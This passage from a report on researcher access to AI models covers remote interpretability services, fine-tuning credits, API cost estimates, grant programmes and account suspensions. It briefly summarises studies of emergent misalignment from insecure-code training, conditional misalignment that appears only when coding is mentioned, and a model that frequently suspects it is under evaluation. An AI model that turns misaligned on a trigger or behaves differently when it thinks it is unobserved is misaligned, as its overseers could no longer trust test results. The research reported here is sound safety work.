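NDIF is much faster for a single experiment because the model is already loaded, but each run is slower. On these figures, a dedicated machine catches up after about eight runs with the small model and about 114 with the large one. For a long study, NDIF's main benefit is that a researcher doesn't have to obtain or manage the GPUs. She may also have to wait for other users. In a test with up to 100 simultaneous users, the median response time rose roughly in line with their number.

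According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the service is free, runs on hardware that includes H200 GPUs at the University of Illinois, and is open only to researchers and teachers with a US affiliation or a US collaborator. Anyone can use NNsight on their own machines. NDIF's *Get Started* lists Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 models of various sizes among the available models. *eDIF* (2025) describes a project to build a compatible service in Europe, where supercomputing centres offered plenty of general computing but nothing designed for this kind of interactive work.

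NDIF also supports some training, since users can remotely train small additions such as LoRA corrections. It has no closed models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that companies could adopt the same design without giving away their weights. That seems technically correct, but the companies would have to be willing to do it.

### Credits for fine-tuning open models

Some services also fine-tune open-weight models through an API. Costa and Vicente used Tinker, from Thinking Machines Lab, to fine-tune two Qwen models with 235 and 397 billion weights, which few university groups could do on their own hardware. In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab announced credit grants for researchers.

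Unlike credits for querying a closed model, these credits let researchers take away the trained weights. Costa and Vicente then recorded the activations of the smaller of the two models as it played 1,000 different characters. After training on insecure code, the activations varied along fewer independent directions than before, most clearly in the final layers. The drop in the last layer was 10.5%, about seven percentage points more than after training on secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference between insecure and secure code was only half a point, so this is modest evidence for their idea that harmful training damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct. They had found the same behavioural changes in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, but could not check those models for the change in activations.

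Tinker sets some options for the user, including which parts of the model receive LoRA corrections. A researcher who wants to vary those options needs her own machines.

### Whether findings carry over to closed models

If open and closed models work similarly, researchers can study model internals on open ones and lose little. Costa and Vicente compared the two fairly directly by fine-tuning two closed and two open models on the same code. GPT-4o graded the models' answers to eight questions from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better-aligned answers.

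| Model | Before | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (closed) | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o (closed) | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B (open) | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B (open) | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Training on insecure code lowered the score in all four models, but the size of the effect is harder to compare because secure code also lowered the Qwen scores. The fairest measure is the gap between the last two columns, which is 52 points for GPT-4.1 and between 21 and 30 for the others. Both kinds of training also made the Qwen models much less coherent, perhaps because the two services train differently. The gap does not establish a fixed difference between closed and open models.

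Other work also finds similarities between open-weight and closed models. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) mixed insecure code with harmless conversations in the training data. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 then looked well behaved in ordinary tests but became misaligned when the instructions mentioned coding, and the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same pattern. The mechanisms may be similar too. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), harmful fine-tuning strengthened the same kinds of feature in four models, including ones for sarcasm, manipulation and role-play. Wang and colleagues saw something similar in GPT-4o, although similar labels don't prove that the features do the same job.

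The choice of open model matters a lot, however. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the insecure-code effect in GPT-4o, but only two of their 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion weights) and Qwen3-235B, showed it in both training runs. Three others showed it in one run. Someone who had tested only a model with eight billion weights would have concluded that the effect did not exist. Larger models tended to show a stronger effect (*r* = 0.67), but that figure is imprecise because it comes from only 13 models and depends heavily on a few very large ones. The training data also mattered, since reckless medical advice produced misaligned answers in all 12 models they tested.

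Practical limits push researchers towards smaller models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* considered only models with 4 to 70 billion weights and excluded "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their weights for each token, because LoRA works differently on them. This made its comparisons cleaner, but both of the models in which Schreiber and Goldstein found a consistent effect are mixture-of-experts models. Interpretability researchers have long studied smaller models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues reviewed 184 papers on the internals of open models and found that the typical model released in 2024 was 10.3 times as large as the typical model studied, up from 2.7 times in 2019–2020.

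Results for the same open model can conflict. Costa and Vicente also tried DeepSeek-V3.1, but dropped it because the insecure version answered most questions with code, and they could score only 18 of 240 answers. Schreiber and Goldstein found their largest effect in that model. The two teams used different tests and different batch sizes, with Costa and Vicente updating the weights after every four examples and Schreiber and Goldstein after every 128. Because the model is open, another team can vary the batch size and find out whether it explains the disagreement.

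On balance, large open models look like good substitutes for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in research on this particular effect. This is weaker evidence than it sounds that they can replace the strongest closed models of late 2026, which are several generations newer and which outsiders can't fine-tune. The researchers Bucknall and Trager interviewed in 2023 had a similar worry about GPT-4, and it applies to any behaviour that open models don't yet show.

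Suspicion of being tested may be one such behaviour, at least in degree. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This raises the same doubt about test results as Apollo's concern over Claude Sonnet 4.5, though it doesn't show that the model would behave worse if it thought it was unobserved. Outside users can't easily check how often the suspicion arises, because they see at most a summary of the model's reasoning.

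A researcher with the weights could look for activations that distinguish tests from ordinary use, suppress them and see whether the model's behavior changes. She could develop the method on an open model, but to test Claude she would need Anthropic to run the experiment or give her access to Claude's internals.

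## Working out what a grant will buy

A $1,000 grant can pay for more than a million short answers from a cheap model, or for fewer than a hundred long runs in which an expensive model uses software tools to complete a task. Applicants can estimate where their study falls in this range before they apply, using the provider's price list and a small test.

### The cost of a set of queries

If a study's prompts are all about the same length, its cost is

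cost = items × conditions × repeats × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

Providers list prices per million tokens, so a researcher has to divide by a million to get the price per token. Suppose she has 500 conversations in which a user disputes a correct answer. She writes four versions of each, each with a different objection, and runs every version ten times, which makes 20,000 calls. Each call sends 1,500 tokens and gets back 1,000. At an illustrative $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, she pays $150 for input and $500 for output, or $650.

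That leaves out the model's reasoning. Providers normally charge the output price for reasoning tokens, because each one takes as much work to generate as a token of the answer. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing*, for example, gives one output price for "response and reasoning". The researcher pays for the full reasoning even if the provider shows her only a summary. If reasoning raises the average output to 5,000 tokens, the study costs $2,650.

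A researcher can't easily guess how long a model's reasoning will be. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, asked Anthropic's cheapest current model to draw a pelican on a bicycle at each of its five effort levels. The drawing cost 0.09 cents at the lowest level and 3.4 cents at the highest, where the model produced 67,647 tokens. At those rates, 20,000 calls would cost $19 at the lowest level and $677 at the highest.

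Cost estimates are also worth calculating twice. An experiment on Claude Opus 3 with 400 samples in each of 20 conditions takes 8,000 calls. If each call uses 3,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, the experiment costs $960 at the prices Anthropic charged for the model, which were $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. Pricing all 32 million tokens as input would give only $480, and typing 200 conditions instead of 20 would turn that into $4,800.

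### What current models would charge

The table below shows what the 20,000 calls would cost at standard rates published between late September and early December 2026. Anthropic's *Pricing* covers Opus and Sonnet, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) covers Fable. The GPT-6.2 Astra price is from TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, a page in a software directory, and the other GPT prices are from OpenAI.

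| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | Cost with 1,000 output tokens per call | Cost with 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $1,040 | $4,240 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Carbon | $4 / $20 | $520 | $2,120 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $3 / $15 | $390 | $1,590 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $260 | $1,060 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $13 | $53 |

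At these rates, a $1,000 grant covers only the cheapest pair if each call uses 5,000 output tokens. The two most expensive models cost 80 times as much per token as the cheapest, so the choice of model usually affects the budget more than anything else in the design.

The table assumes that every model uses the same number of tokens for the same text, which isn't quite true. Willison found that Haiku 5.5 used about 1.25 times as many tokens as Haiku 4.5 for the same long prompt. A researcher comparing two models should count the tokens in her own prompts with each provider's tool.

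Long prompts can also cost more per token. Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much once a prompt passes 100,000 tokens. If a request to GPT-6.2 Astra has more than 272,000 input tokens, OpenAI doubles the input price and raises the output price by half for the whole request. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 have no such surcharge. Anthropic and OpenAI both charge $10 per 1,000 web searches. Both also add 10% on their recent models when a customer needs processing to stay in a particular region, which a university's data rules may require.

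### Batch discounts and caching

OpenAI and Anthropic halve the price of both input and output for batch jobs, in which the researcher submits many requests together and collects the answers later. Most survey-style experiments can wait, so this is the easiest saving. Batching brings the 5,000-token version of her study down to $530 on Sonnet 5.5 and $1,060 on Opus 5.5. TrustList reports that OpenAI has also begun offering discounts of 30% and 40% for requests that can wait two or eight hours.

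Caching saves money when many calls begin with the same text. The provider stores the results of processing that text and reuses them, so it charges less for reading the text again. Anthropic normally charges 1.25 times the input price to store text for five minutes and 0.1 times the input price for each later use. Over *m* calls, a shared opening therefore costs

(1.25 + 0.1(*m* − 1)) / *m*

of what it would cost without caching. With ten repeats of the same prompt this is 21.5%, so the $150 input bill in the first example falls to about $32. The repeats are still separate samples, because the cache holds the processed prompt and the model writes a new answer each time.

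Caching doesn't reduce the cost of output, though. It takes 18% off the $650 study but only 4% off the $2,650 one, where reasoning makes up most of the bill. With caching and the batch discount together, the larger study still costs $1,266. She would save more by lowering the effort level, but then her results would describe the model at that lower level.

### Why agent runs cost more

An agent is a model that works in steps, for example by running a program, reading the result and deciding what to do next. At each step, the software normally sends the model the whole history again. If every step adds *a* tokens to the history, a run of *s* steps uses

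*a* × *s*(*s* + 1) / 2

input tokens. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the input. With 50 steps and 2,000 tokens added at each, one run reads 2.55 million tokens, although the final history contains only 100,000.

On Opus 5.5, that input costs $10.20. If the model writes 500 tokens at each step, the output adds another $0.50, and $1,000 buys 93 runs. Nearly all the input is repeated, and Anthropic charges only 5% of the input price to reuse cached text on this model, so caching cuts the cost per run to about $1.49 and $1,000 buys about 670 runs. The discount applies only if each step starts before the cache expires and the program doesn't edit the start of the history. Batch prices rarely help, since each step has to wait for the one before.

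Real studies show a similar gap between simple queries and agent runs. Trials in the 2026 study of strategic games cost less than four cents each. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a 2025 project that tested nine models on nine agent benchmarks, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, or $1.84 each. At that average, a $1,000 grant would cover one model attempting 100 tasks five times. The project also found that higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of its comparisons, so the most expensive setting isn't always the best.

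### The same $1,000 spent on processors

GPU rental prices vary with the supplier, the chip and the length of the contract. The five-year Amazon reservation that Khandelwal and colleagues priced in 2024 cost about $1.85 per GPU-hour, and short rentals of newer chips usually cost more. For an H100, $1,000 buys 333 GPU-hours at an illustrative price of $3 per hour, 500 at $2 and 250 at $4. A researcher would need a quote before relying on any of these figures.

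To compare this with an API, she can convert it into a price per token. If *g* GPUs cost *h* dollars an hour each and together produce *v* tokens per second, a million tokens cost

*g* × *h* / (0.0036 × *v*)

dollars. Suppose four H100s run an open-weight model with 70 billion weights and produce 2,000 tokens per second by answering many prompts at once. A million tokens then cost $1.67, and the grant lasts 83 hours and produces 600 million tokens. The same money buys 100 million output tokens from Sonnet 5.5 or two billion from GPT-6 Luna, before counting input.

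Renting GPUs is not necessarily a cheaper way to generate text than using an API. An API provider can keep its machines busy and spread their cost over thousands of customers, while a researcher who rents GPUs pays for them even when she is fixing her code. If they sit idle half the time, each token costs her twice as much as it would if they were always in use.

The comparison is very different when she needs the weights. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, so repeating the Louvre experiment on it with ten tokens at every layer would take 800 patched runs. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues measured about two seconds per run on a dedicated machine. If hers is as fast, the experiment would take 27 minutes and cost about $5 for one pair of sentences, so $1,000 would cover nearly 190 pairs.

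Fine-tuning is affordable too. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, and an H100 running at a realistic 40% of its rated speed does about 4 × 10¹⁴ per second. With 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each, one pass through the data on a 70-billion-weight model needs 1.26 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 53 minutes on one GPU. The weights must be split over several GPUs, which shortens the run but doesn't change the total GPU time. In practice, loading, communication between GPUs and mistakes add time. Even if her runs took ten times as long, she could train 38 versions.

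A training run from scratch has to be much smaller. A common rule of thumb is to use about 20 tokens of training data per weight. At that ratio, the grant's 333 GPU-hours would train a model with about two billion weights on 40 billion tokens, if nothing went wrong. An experiment that compares two sets of training data with three random seeds needs six runs, which reduces each model to about 800 million weights. Models of that size could be enough to study how training data affects simple behaviour, but they may not show the behaviour she noticed in a commercial chatbot.

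### What falling prices change

API budgets go out of date quickly, usually in the researcher's favour. The 13-fold yearly fall in cost that Roodman estimated is an average across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% for about 30 cents per question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for about 0.04 cents per question.

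Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, puts that drop at roughly 725-fold. This is an unusually favourable example, since the average rate of 13-fold a year would give about 47-fold over 18 months. The rate also depends on the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and only 3.23-fold on another. An applicant shouldn't budget for a 13-fold yearly saving unless she has tested her own task.

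A researcher who just needs a model good enough to label newspaper paragraphs can benefit fully from falling prices. At the average rate of decline, credits spent six months into a grant buy about 3.6 times as much of this work as credits spent on the first day. However, the saving comes mainly from moving to a newer model, which a researcher studying one particular model can't do halfway through the study.

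The price of an existing model often stays the same. Anthropic still listed Claude Opus 4 at $15 and $75 per million tokens in October 2026, when the far more capable Opus 5.5 cost $4 and $20. There are exceptions, such as the 80% cut to the price of GPT-5.6 Luna in July 2026, recorded in a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Sol now costs over 20% less*. OpenAI then priced GPT-6 Sol and Luna at no more than half as much as their predecessors, according to a September report, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026).

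Studies of the strongest models have gained much less. Claude Opus 3, Anthropic's top model in March 2024, cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. Fable 5.2 costs $8 and $40, so the price per token has only about halved in more than two and a half years. Opus 3 also answered without a separate reasoning stage, so a Fable answer with several thousand tokens of reasoning can easily cost more than an Opus 3 answer did. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that its new models need fewer output tokens for demanding tasks, which helps, but researchers tend to set longer tasks as agents become able to complete them.

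Prices can also go up. Google Cloud charged $2 and $10 for Gemini 4 Carbon until a promotion ended on 30 November 2026, then $4 and $20. The 5,000-token study would have cost $1,060 in November and costs $2,120 in December. The price of Gemini 3.8 Flash is due to double on 1 January 2027. An applicant should check whether a price is promotional and budget with the later price if her study might run past the promotion's end date.

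### Rate limits, a pilot and a reserve

A researcher with enough credit may still be unable to spend it quickly, because providers limit how many requests or tokens an account can use per minute. The 20,000 calls with reasoning use 130 million tokens, which take at least 5.4 hours at a limit of 400,000 tokens per minute and three days at 30,000. Three days is tolerable for a single run, but not for a team that finds a bug a week before a conference deadline and has to repeat the run.

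New accounts usually start with low limits. Anthropic has three standard tiers: Start, Build and Scale. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, grant holders can ask for higher limits, but those on the free tier must first register a payment card. OpenAI places a temporary $5 hold on the card but still deducts charges from the credits. It makes sense to request higher limits before the study starts.

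A pilot replaces most of the guesses in the formula with measurements. She could run 200 of the 20,000 calls, drawn at random from all the items and conditions because difficult items tend to produce longer reasoning. At $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, this costs about $27. She should use the mean output length, since a few very long answers can account for much of the bill and the median would not reflect them. Suppose the pilot's mean is 5,000 tokens and its standard deviation is 6,000. The standard error is 424 tokens, so the true mean could plausibly be as high as 5,830, which would raise the cost of the full study from $2,650 to about $3,070.

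She also needs money for failures and for peer review. Some calls return an answer her program can't read, and she pays for those. Google Cloud doesn't charge for most failed requests, but since 13 November 2026 it has charged for very long Gemini 4 answers even if the connection times out. Reviewers often ask for another condition or another model, perhaps months after the main run. The following budget uses Sonnet 5.5 with 5,000 output tokens per call:

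| Use of the $1,000 | Cost |
|---|---|
| Pilot of 200 calls at the standard price | $11 |
| Main run of 20,000 calls in batch | $530 |
| Repeating 10% of the calls | $53 |
| One extra condition for reviewers, in batch | $133 |
| Unspent | $273 |

This works, but it can't cover a full repeat on GPT-6 Sol, which would cost another $530. If she expects reviewers to want a second model, she should plan a smaller main run.

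### Signs that a study was cut to fit its credits

Some ways of saving money do little harm. The standard-error formula for repeated queries, with the same variances as before (*B* = 0.09 between questions and *W* = 0.12 between repeated answers), shows what she loses by shrinking the $2,650 study to $530:

| Design for each condition | Cost of all four conditions | Standard error for one condition |
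|---|---|---|
| 500 items, 10 repeats | $2,650 | 1.4 percentage points |
| 500 items, 2 repeats | $530 | 1.7 percentage points |
| 100 items, 10 repeats | $530 | 3.2 percentage points |

Cutting the repeats saves the researcher 80% of the money and reduces precision very little, so a reviewer shouldn't assume a study is weak because it uses only two. Repeats matter more if she wants to know how consistently the model answers each question. They also matter more if she compares conditions on the same questions, because much of the variation between questions then cancels out.

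Having too few items is a more serious problem. If a study tests two separate groups of 50 questions, asks each question once, and the model gives in about 30% of the time, the study can't reliably detect a difference smaller than about 18 percentage points, so a result of "no significant difference" means very little.

A reviewer should also check whether the model suits the claim. GPT-6 Luna may be excellent for labelling text, but results from Luna at low effort are weak support for a conclusion about what the best models can't do. A low cap on output tokens can also make a model look less capable than it is, by cutting off an agent or a long chain of reasoning before it reaches an answer. The reviewer can put the paper's numbers into the cost formula to see what the stronger model, or the missing items, would have cost. It's reasonable to ask for an extra run that costs $50, but if it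 would cost $4,000, the researcher may have to narrow her claim instead.

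## Getting a grant and keeping access

A $2,650 study would cost nearly three times OpenAI's largest research grant, but only about 5% of Anthropic's. Size alone isn't a good enough reason to choose one over the other, because Anthropic's larger programme is for people who use its models to do science, while OpenAI's is mainly for people who study the risks and social effects of AI. The credits also expire at different times, and either company can cut off a researcher who breaks its rules.

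### The three main programmes

OpenAI's Researcher Access Program, Anthropic's AI for Science and Google's Gemini Academic Program were all taking applications in the second half of 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest award | $1,000 | $50,000 per project | Not stated |
| Who can apply | People at universities and research organisations, and nonprofits that do research | Researchers, normally attached to a research institution | Academic faculty, staff and PhD students |
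| Favoured subjects | Responsible use, risks and social effects of AI | Science done with Claude, at first mostly biology | Evaluation, scientific discovery, robotics, agents, and work with images and sound |
| Review | Every three months | First Monday of each month | Monthly |
| Expiry | 12 months | Six months | Not stated |
| Models | Any publicly available model | Public models, with limits in biology and chemistry | Gemini models |

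Anthropic has raised its award limit from $20,000 to $50,000. AI for Science began in May 2025 with the lower limit, according to the University of British Columbia's notice *Anthropic's AI for Science Program Opens for Applications* (2025). In August 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* announced the higher limit and invited applications from fields beyond biology. Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions*, published on 28 October 2026, names 20 partner organisations and mentions hundreds of supported projects. But an Anthropic help page still lists the old limit alongside the six-month expiry, so anyone who applies for more than $20,000 should confirm how long the credits will last.

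Google's grants are harder to plan for. *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research* offers credits and higher rate limits but gives no amounts, and Google can remove both the credits and the API access at its discretion. Applicants should get an amount and an end date in writing before they budget for the credits.

Credits can take months to arrive. OpenAI reviews applications in March, June, September and December, and issues credits four to six weeks after each review. Someone who applies on 1 April, just after the March review, might not receive credits until mid-August. Anthropic applicants wait at most five weeks for a review. Anthropic doesn't reply individually to unsuccessful applicants, so silence may be the only sign of a rejection. It notes that they can buy credits in the meantime.

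Six months is also a short time for an academic project. If credits arrive in January, they expire in July. Reviewers of a paper submitted in May may ask for another experimental condition in August, and the researcher would have to pay for that run some other way. OpenAI gives researchers 12 months, but it doesn't extend or top up grants, so a grant holder who needs more has to apply again and describe her progress. Large grants can also be difficult to use in time. Using $50,000 in six months means spending about $1,900 a week, and a lab that needs the first three months to build its software has to spend twice as fast afterwards.

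### Matching the proposal to the programme

The researcher who wants to know how often a chatbot gives in to users could reasonably apply to OpenAI, which lists alignment among its subjects, or to Google, which wants better tests of factuality and instruction following. Anthropic's AI for Science programme is a poor fit because its selection criteria at launch included AI's ability to speed up the applicant's work, and she is studying Claude itself. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), a Mozilla Foundation-supported review of six AI companies, records that in August 2024 Anthropic had a separate programme that gave $1,000 in credits for safety and alignment research. She would need to ask whether it still takes applications.

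OpenAI has published two descriptions of its programme that list different subjects. The one on its grants site includes interpretability, robustness and work that draws on fields such as philosophy. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application* lists none of these, but includes economic effects, human–AI interaction and how models generalise to new tasks. OpenAI describes the questions on the grants site as illustrative and welcomes others. A topic on only one list is therefore still worth proposing, preferably with an explanation of how it relates to the responsible use of AI.

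Anthropic judges applications on scientific merit, likely impact, technical feasibility and biosecurity. Merit includes the team's record with AI and in its own subject, and feasibility means how useful Claude would be for the task. A biologist with no AI publications can address both criteria with a small pilot that compares Claude's answers with an expert's on the actual data.

### Free chat accounts

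Free accounts for chat products are a different kind of support from API credits. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* promised free access for 100,000 academics through 2027, starting with 10,000 at selected institutions. Each could invite four collaborators. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* reported that a place was roughly equivalent to a year of OpenAI's $200-a-month Pro account.

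New awards are less generous than earlier ones. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* offers three seats on the cheaper Plus plan for up to 12 months, one for the approved researcher and two for collaborators. Applicants must be research faculty or postdocs who have published in an eligible field in the past three years. The eligible fields include computer science, biology and physics, but no social sciences. Earlier recipients keep their original terms.

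Under Anthropic's similar offer for labs, the *Claude Team plan for scientists* (2026), the first 10,000 scientists get standard seats free for a year, or premium seats for $15 a month. The offer doesn't cover the API, and Anthropic can end it if a lab goes 90 days without using Claude. A lab also can't combine it with another credit programme unless Anthropic says otherwise at sign-up. Yet in its August announcement, Anthropic encourages labs that outgrow their seats to apply for AI for Science credits, so a lab that wants both should ask Anthropic before accepting the seats.

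These accounts can help a researcher write code, check a proof or search the literature, but they are a poor way to run the 20,000-call experiment. Their usage limits are designed for interactive use, and a chat product may give the model instructions that the user can't see. Harrington and Vermeulen mention that OpenAI's DALL-E and Google's Gemini image generators added words to users' prompts to make the people in the pictures more diverse. Anyone who measured the diversity of those pictures was partly measuring the effect of the added words.

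Researchers with confidential material should also read the data terms. OpenAI says it doesn't train models on data from these academic accounts by default, but it may study how academics use them and combine that data with public information. It publishes the findings only in aggregate.

### Terms that can stop a study

A research grant doesn't exempt anyone from the provider's usage policy. OpenAI and Anthropic both say so, and Anthropic applies this even to researchers who deliberately test its safeguards. Its staff act when the share of an organisation's prompts that break the rules passes a threshold. Anthropic also recommends that large research programmes share one account, which makes it easy to add and remove people but means one project's violations could interrupt everyone else's work. The group should agree in advance who may run sensitive tests, and discuss those tests with Anthropic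 first.

These policies can also affect researchers who don't study safeguards. A historian who wants a model to classify wartime propaganda, or a psychologist who studies responses to abusive messages, has to send the model text that a filter may treat as a violation. A pilot with a few of the most difficult examples can check for this using few credits.

Commercial API terms also commonly restrict using outputs to develop competing models. This matters for researchers who label examples with a strong closed model and then train a small open-weight model on those labels. A classifier for newspaper paragraphs hardly competes with ChatGPT, but a general assistant trained on ChatGPT's answers might. In doubtful cases, researchers should ask the provider in writing before generating the data, especially if they plan to release the trained weights.

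OpenAI tells applicants to read its sharing and publication policy before they apply. Themed grants can come with further conditions. In July 2026, Anthropic (2026) invited proposals on rare genetic diseases and offered up to $50,000 in credits over six months. It said outputs from the basic-science part of the scheme would become public on the website of the Monarch Initiative, an international research consortium. A team with patient data or a planned patent would have to decide what it could share before accepting.

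Eligibility depends more on where applicants are based than on their nationality. OpenAI requires applicants to be based in a country where it offers its API, and Google also limits its programme to supported countries. An international team should check that every member works in a supported country, because a co-author elsewhere may be unable to repeat the analysis.

### How researchers lose access

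#### Suspended accounts

Harrington and Vermeulen report, citing earlier work by Longpre and colleagues, that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts used for public-interest research. Enforcement seemed rare overall. In one case, researchers tested whether Midjourney's image generator would produce material that might infringe copyright, and Midjourney closed several of their paid accounts without a refund.

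Companies have difficulty telling a researcher who tests a safeguard from a person who wants to defeat it, since both may send much the same prompts, but a mistaken suspension can ruin a study. OpenAI tells researchers who think it has suspended them in error to appeal through its help centre, but its guidance on research grants gives no deadline for an answer. It also doesn't reinstate expired credits, so a long appeal uses up part of the grant period. In 2024, Harrington and Vermeulen found that OpenAI didn't explain to users why it had acted in their specific case, which makes an appeal harder to write. Having the approved proposal, any ethics approval and a log of the queries ready to send would help.

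#### Regional restrictions

Access can also end because of a government decision. In June 2026, Turner reported in *Anthropic Expands Life Sciences Push With Claude Science* that Anthropic was preparing to restore global access to Claude Fable 5 after the US lifted export controls. A researcher who had lost access couldn't have continued a study of Fable 5, even with a full balance of credits.

#### Models for approved users

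Some models are available only to certain users. In August 2026 Anthropic said that researchers in biology and chemistry would be limited to its Opus models for now, because Fable blocks professional biology and drug-development queries that could also help someone cause harm. The company was working with the US government on a program to give life scientists access to its Mythos models, and had enrolled the first participants. AI for Science credits don't cover models that Anthropic hasn't released to the public.

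A biologist with $50,000 in credits may therefore be unable to use the models a mathematician can use with the same grant. The rare-disease scheme was a little more flexible, since Anthropic said projects likely to trigger its biology filters might be eligible for exemptions. An applicant who needs an exemption should request it in the proposal, because a refusal in the second month would leave her only four months to redesign the work.

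#### A change of university

OpenAI ties credits to the account and institution named in the application and won't transfer them. A postdoc who moves in October has to apply again from her new university. OpenAI would review that application in December, and the new credits would arrive in late January or early February. She can avoid most of the gap by finishing the main run before she moves. In a larger group, it may be safer for a permanent staff member to hold the grant.

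A researcher can also keep her account and her credits but lose the model, if the provider retires it.

### Safe-harbour proposals

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that companies give good-faith researchers both legal and technical protection.

The legal protection would be a promise not to sue. The main worry in the United States is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation and lets companies bring civil claims. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), ruling that people who are entitled to access information don't break it by using that access for an improper purpose. Harrington and Vermeulen think a researcher who only sends prompts through an authorised account has arguably just breached the terms of service, but they consider the law unclear. The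 Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't prevent companies from suing.

The technical protection would keep the researcher's account open. Harrington and Vermeulen describe two versions:

- The researcher registers her identity and research plan with the company in advance. If the company's monitoring flags her account, staff compare her queries with the plan before they act.
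- The company gives API keys to several independent organisations. Each authorises researchers in its own network and takes responsibility for any misuse.

Longpre and colleagues also wanted independent reviewers to handle appeals, with guaranteed response times. Both versions have drawbacks. A researcher who registers tells the company in advance that she plans to look for faults in its product, and outside organisations that hold keys may mostly help people they already know. Still, either version would be better for a researcher than explaining herself for the first time after a suspension.

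A second paper led by Longpre, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), focused on what happens after someone finds a fault in a model. It proposed standard reports, legal protection for people who submit them, and a shared system for sending the reports to other companies whose models may have the same fault.

Companies have given researchers more legal protection than technical protection. By August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had explicit safe harbours for good-faith security research, but Harrington and Vermeulen couldn't establish whether any company they reviewed had one for safety research. The difference matters because a model can give dangerous advice even when the company's computers are secure.

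Exempting researchers from moderation is technically possible. At a public event in 2023, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Cohere supplied test versions of their APIs that didn't ban people for inappropriate prompts. The 2,244 participants worked on secure laptops, which made misuse easier to control than with ordinary accounts. But AI for Science still gives no exemption to researchers who test safeguards. The possible exemptions for rare-disease projects are for scientists who use the model, but they are closer to what Longpre and colleagues had in mind because the company considers a project before its filters interrupt the work.

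### Whether companies steer research

Harrington and Vermeulen concluded that AI companies act as gatekeepers and can favour research that suits their priorities or threatens their business less. They did most of the work in March and April 2024, using public documents and interviews, and updated parts of it that August. Much of their evidence concerns companies' ability to favour some research. For example, applicants have to disclose their plans, and OpenAI and Cohere publish lists of preferred subjects. They also cite Longpre and colleagues on backlogs, which they attribute partly to companies devoting few resources to selection, and on a "strong impression" that knowing OpenAI employees helped applicants.

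Their most concrete example comes from a US government pilot that distributes donated AI resources. Anthropic gave credits to ten researchers for projects related to climate change, and excluded evaluations of Claude. The exclusion looks bad but may be innocent, because Anthropic was running a separate programme for safety research at the time, which let people study Claude but gave them only $1,000 each.

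None of this proves that a company has rejected a proposal because the results might embarrass it. An outsider would need to see the rejected proposals to find out. But a company's choice of proposals could influence a field even if nobody interfered with the findings and every resulting paper was honest. Suppose a company receives 100 proposals to look for faults in its model and 100 to use the model for something else. If it funds ten of the first kind and 30 of the second, fault-finding projects fall from half of the proposals submitted to a quarter of those funded.

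Since 2024, the largest new offers have gone to people who use AI for science. Anthropic now offers these projects up to $50,000, compared with the $1,000 it offered safety researchers in 2024. OpenAI has committed more than $250 million through 2027 to outside scientific research, while its Researcher Access Program still gives at most $1,000. Axios pointed out that the free ChatGPT accounts were aimed at mathematics and the sciences in general, and did not help researchers who study AI and want access to weights and training data.

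The rare-disease call is a clear case of a company choosing a topic. Anthropic said projects are more productive when several grantees work on related questions and exchange advice. That is a respectable reason, and charities and governments also fund chosen topics, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the field. Tech.co's *Anthropic Targets Life Sciences Sector with New Claude Tool*, about an earlier product launch, reports that Anthropic's Kauderer-Abrams said the company wanted "a meaningful percentage" of the world's life-science work to run on Claude. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026) suggests that OpenAI could benefit commercially too, because colleagues of the academics with free accounts might go on to buy subscriptions or API access.

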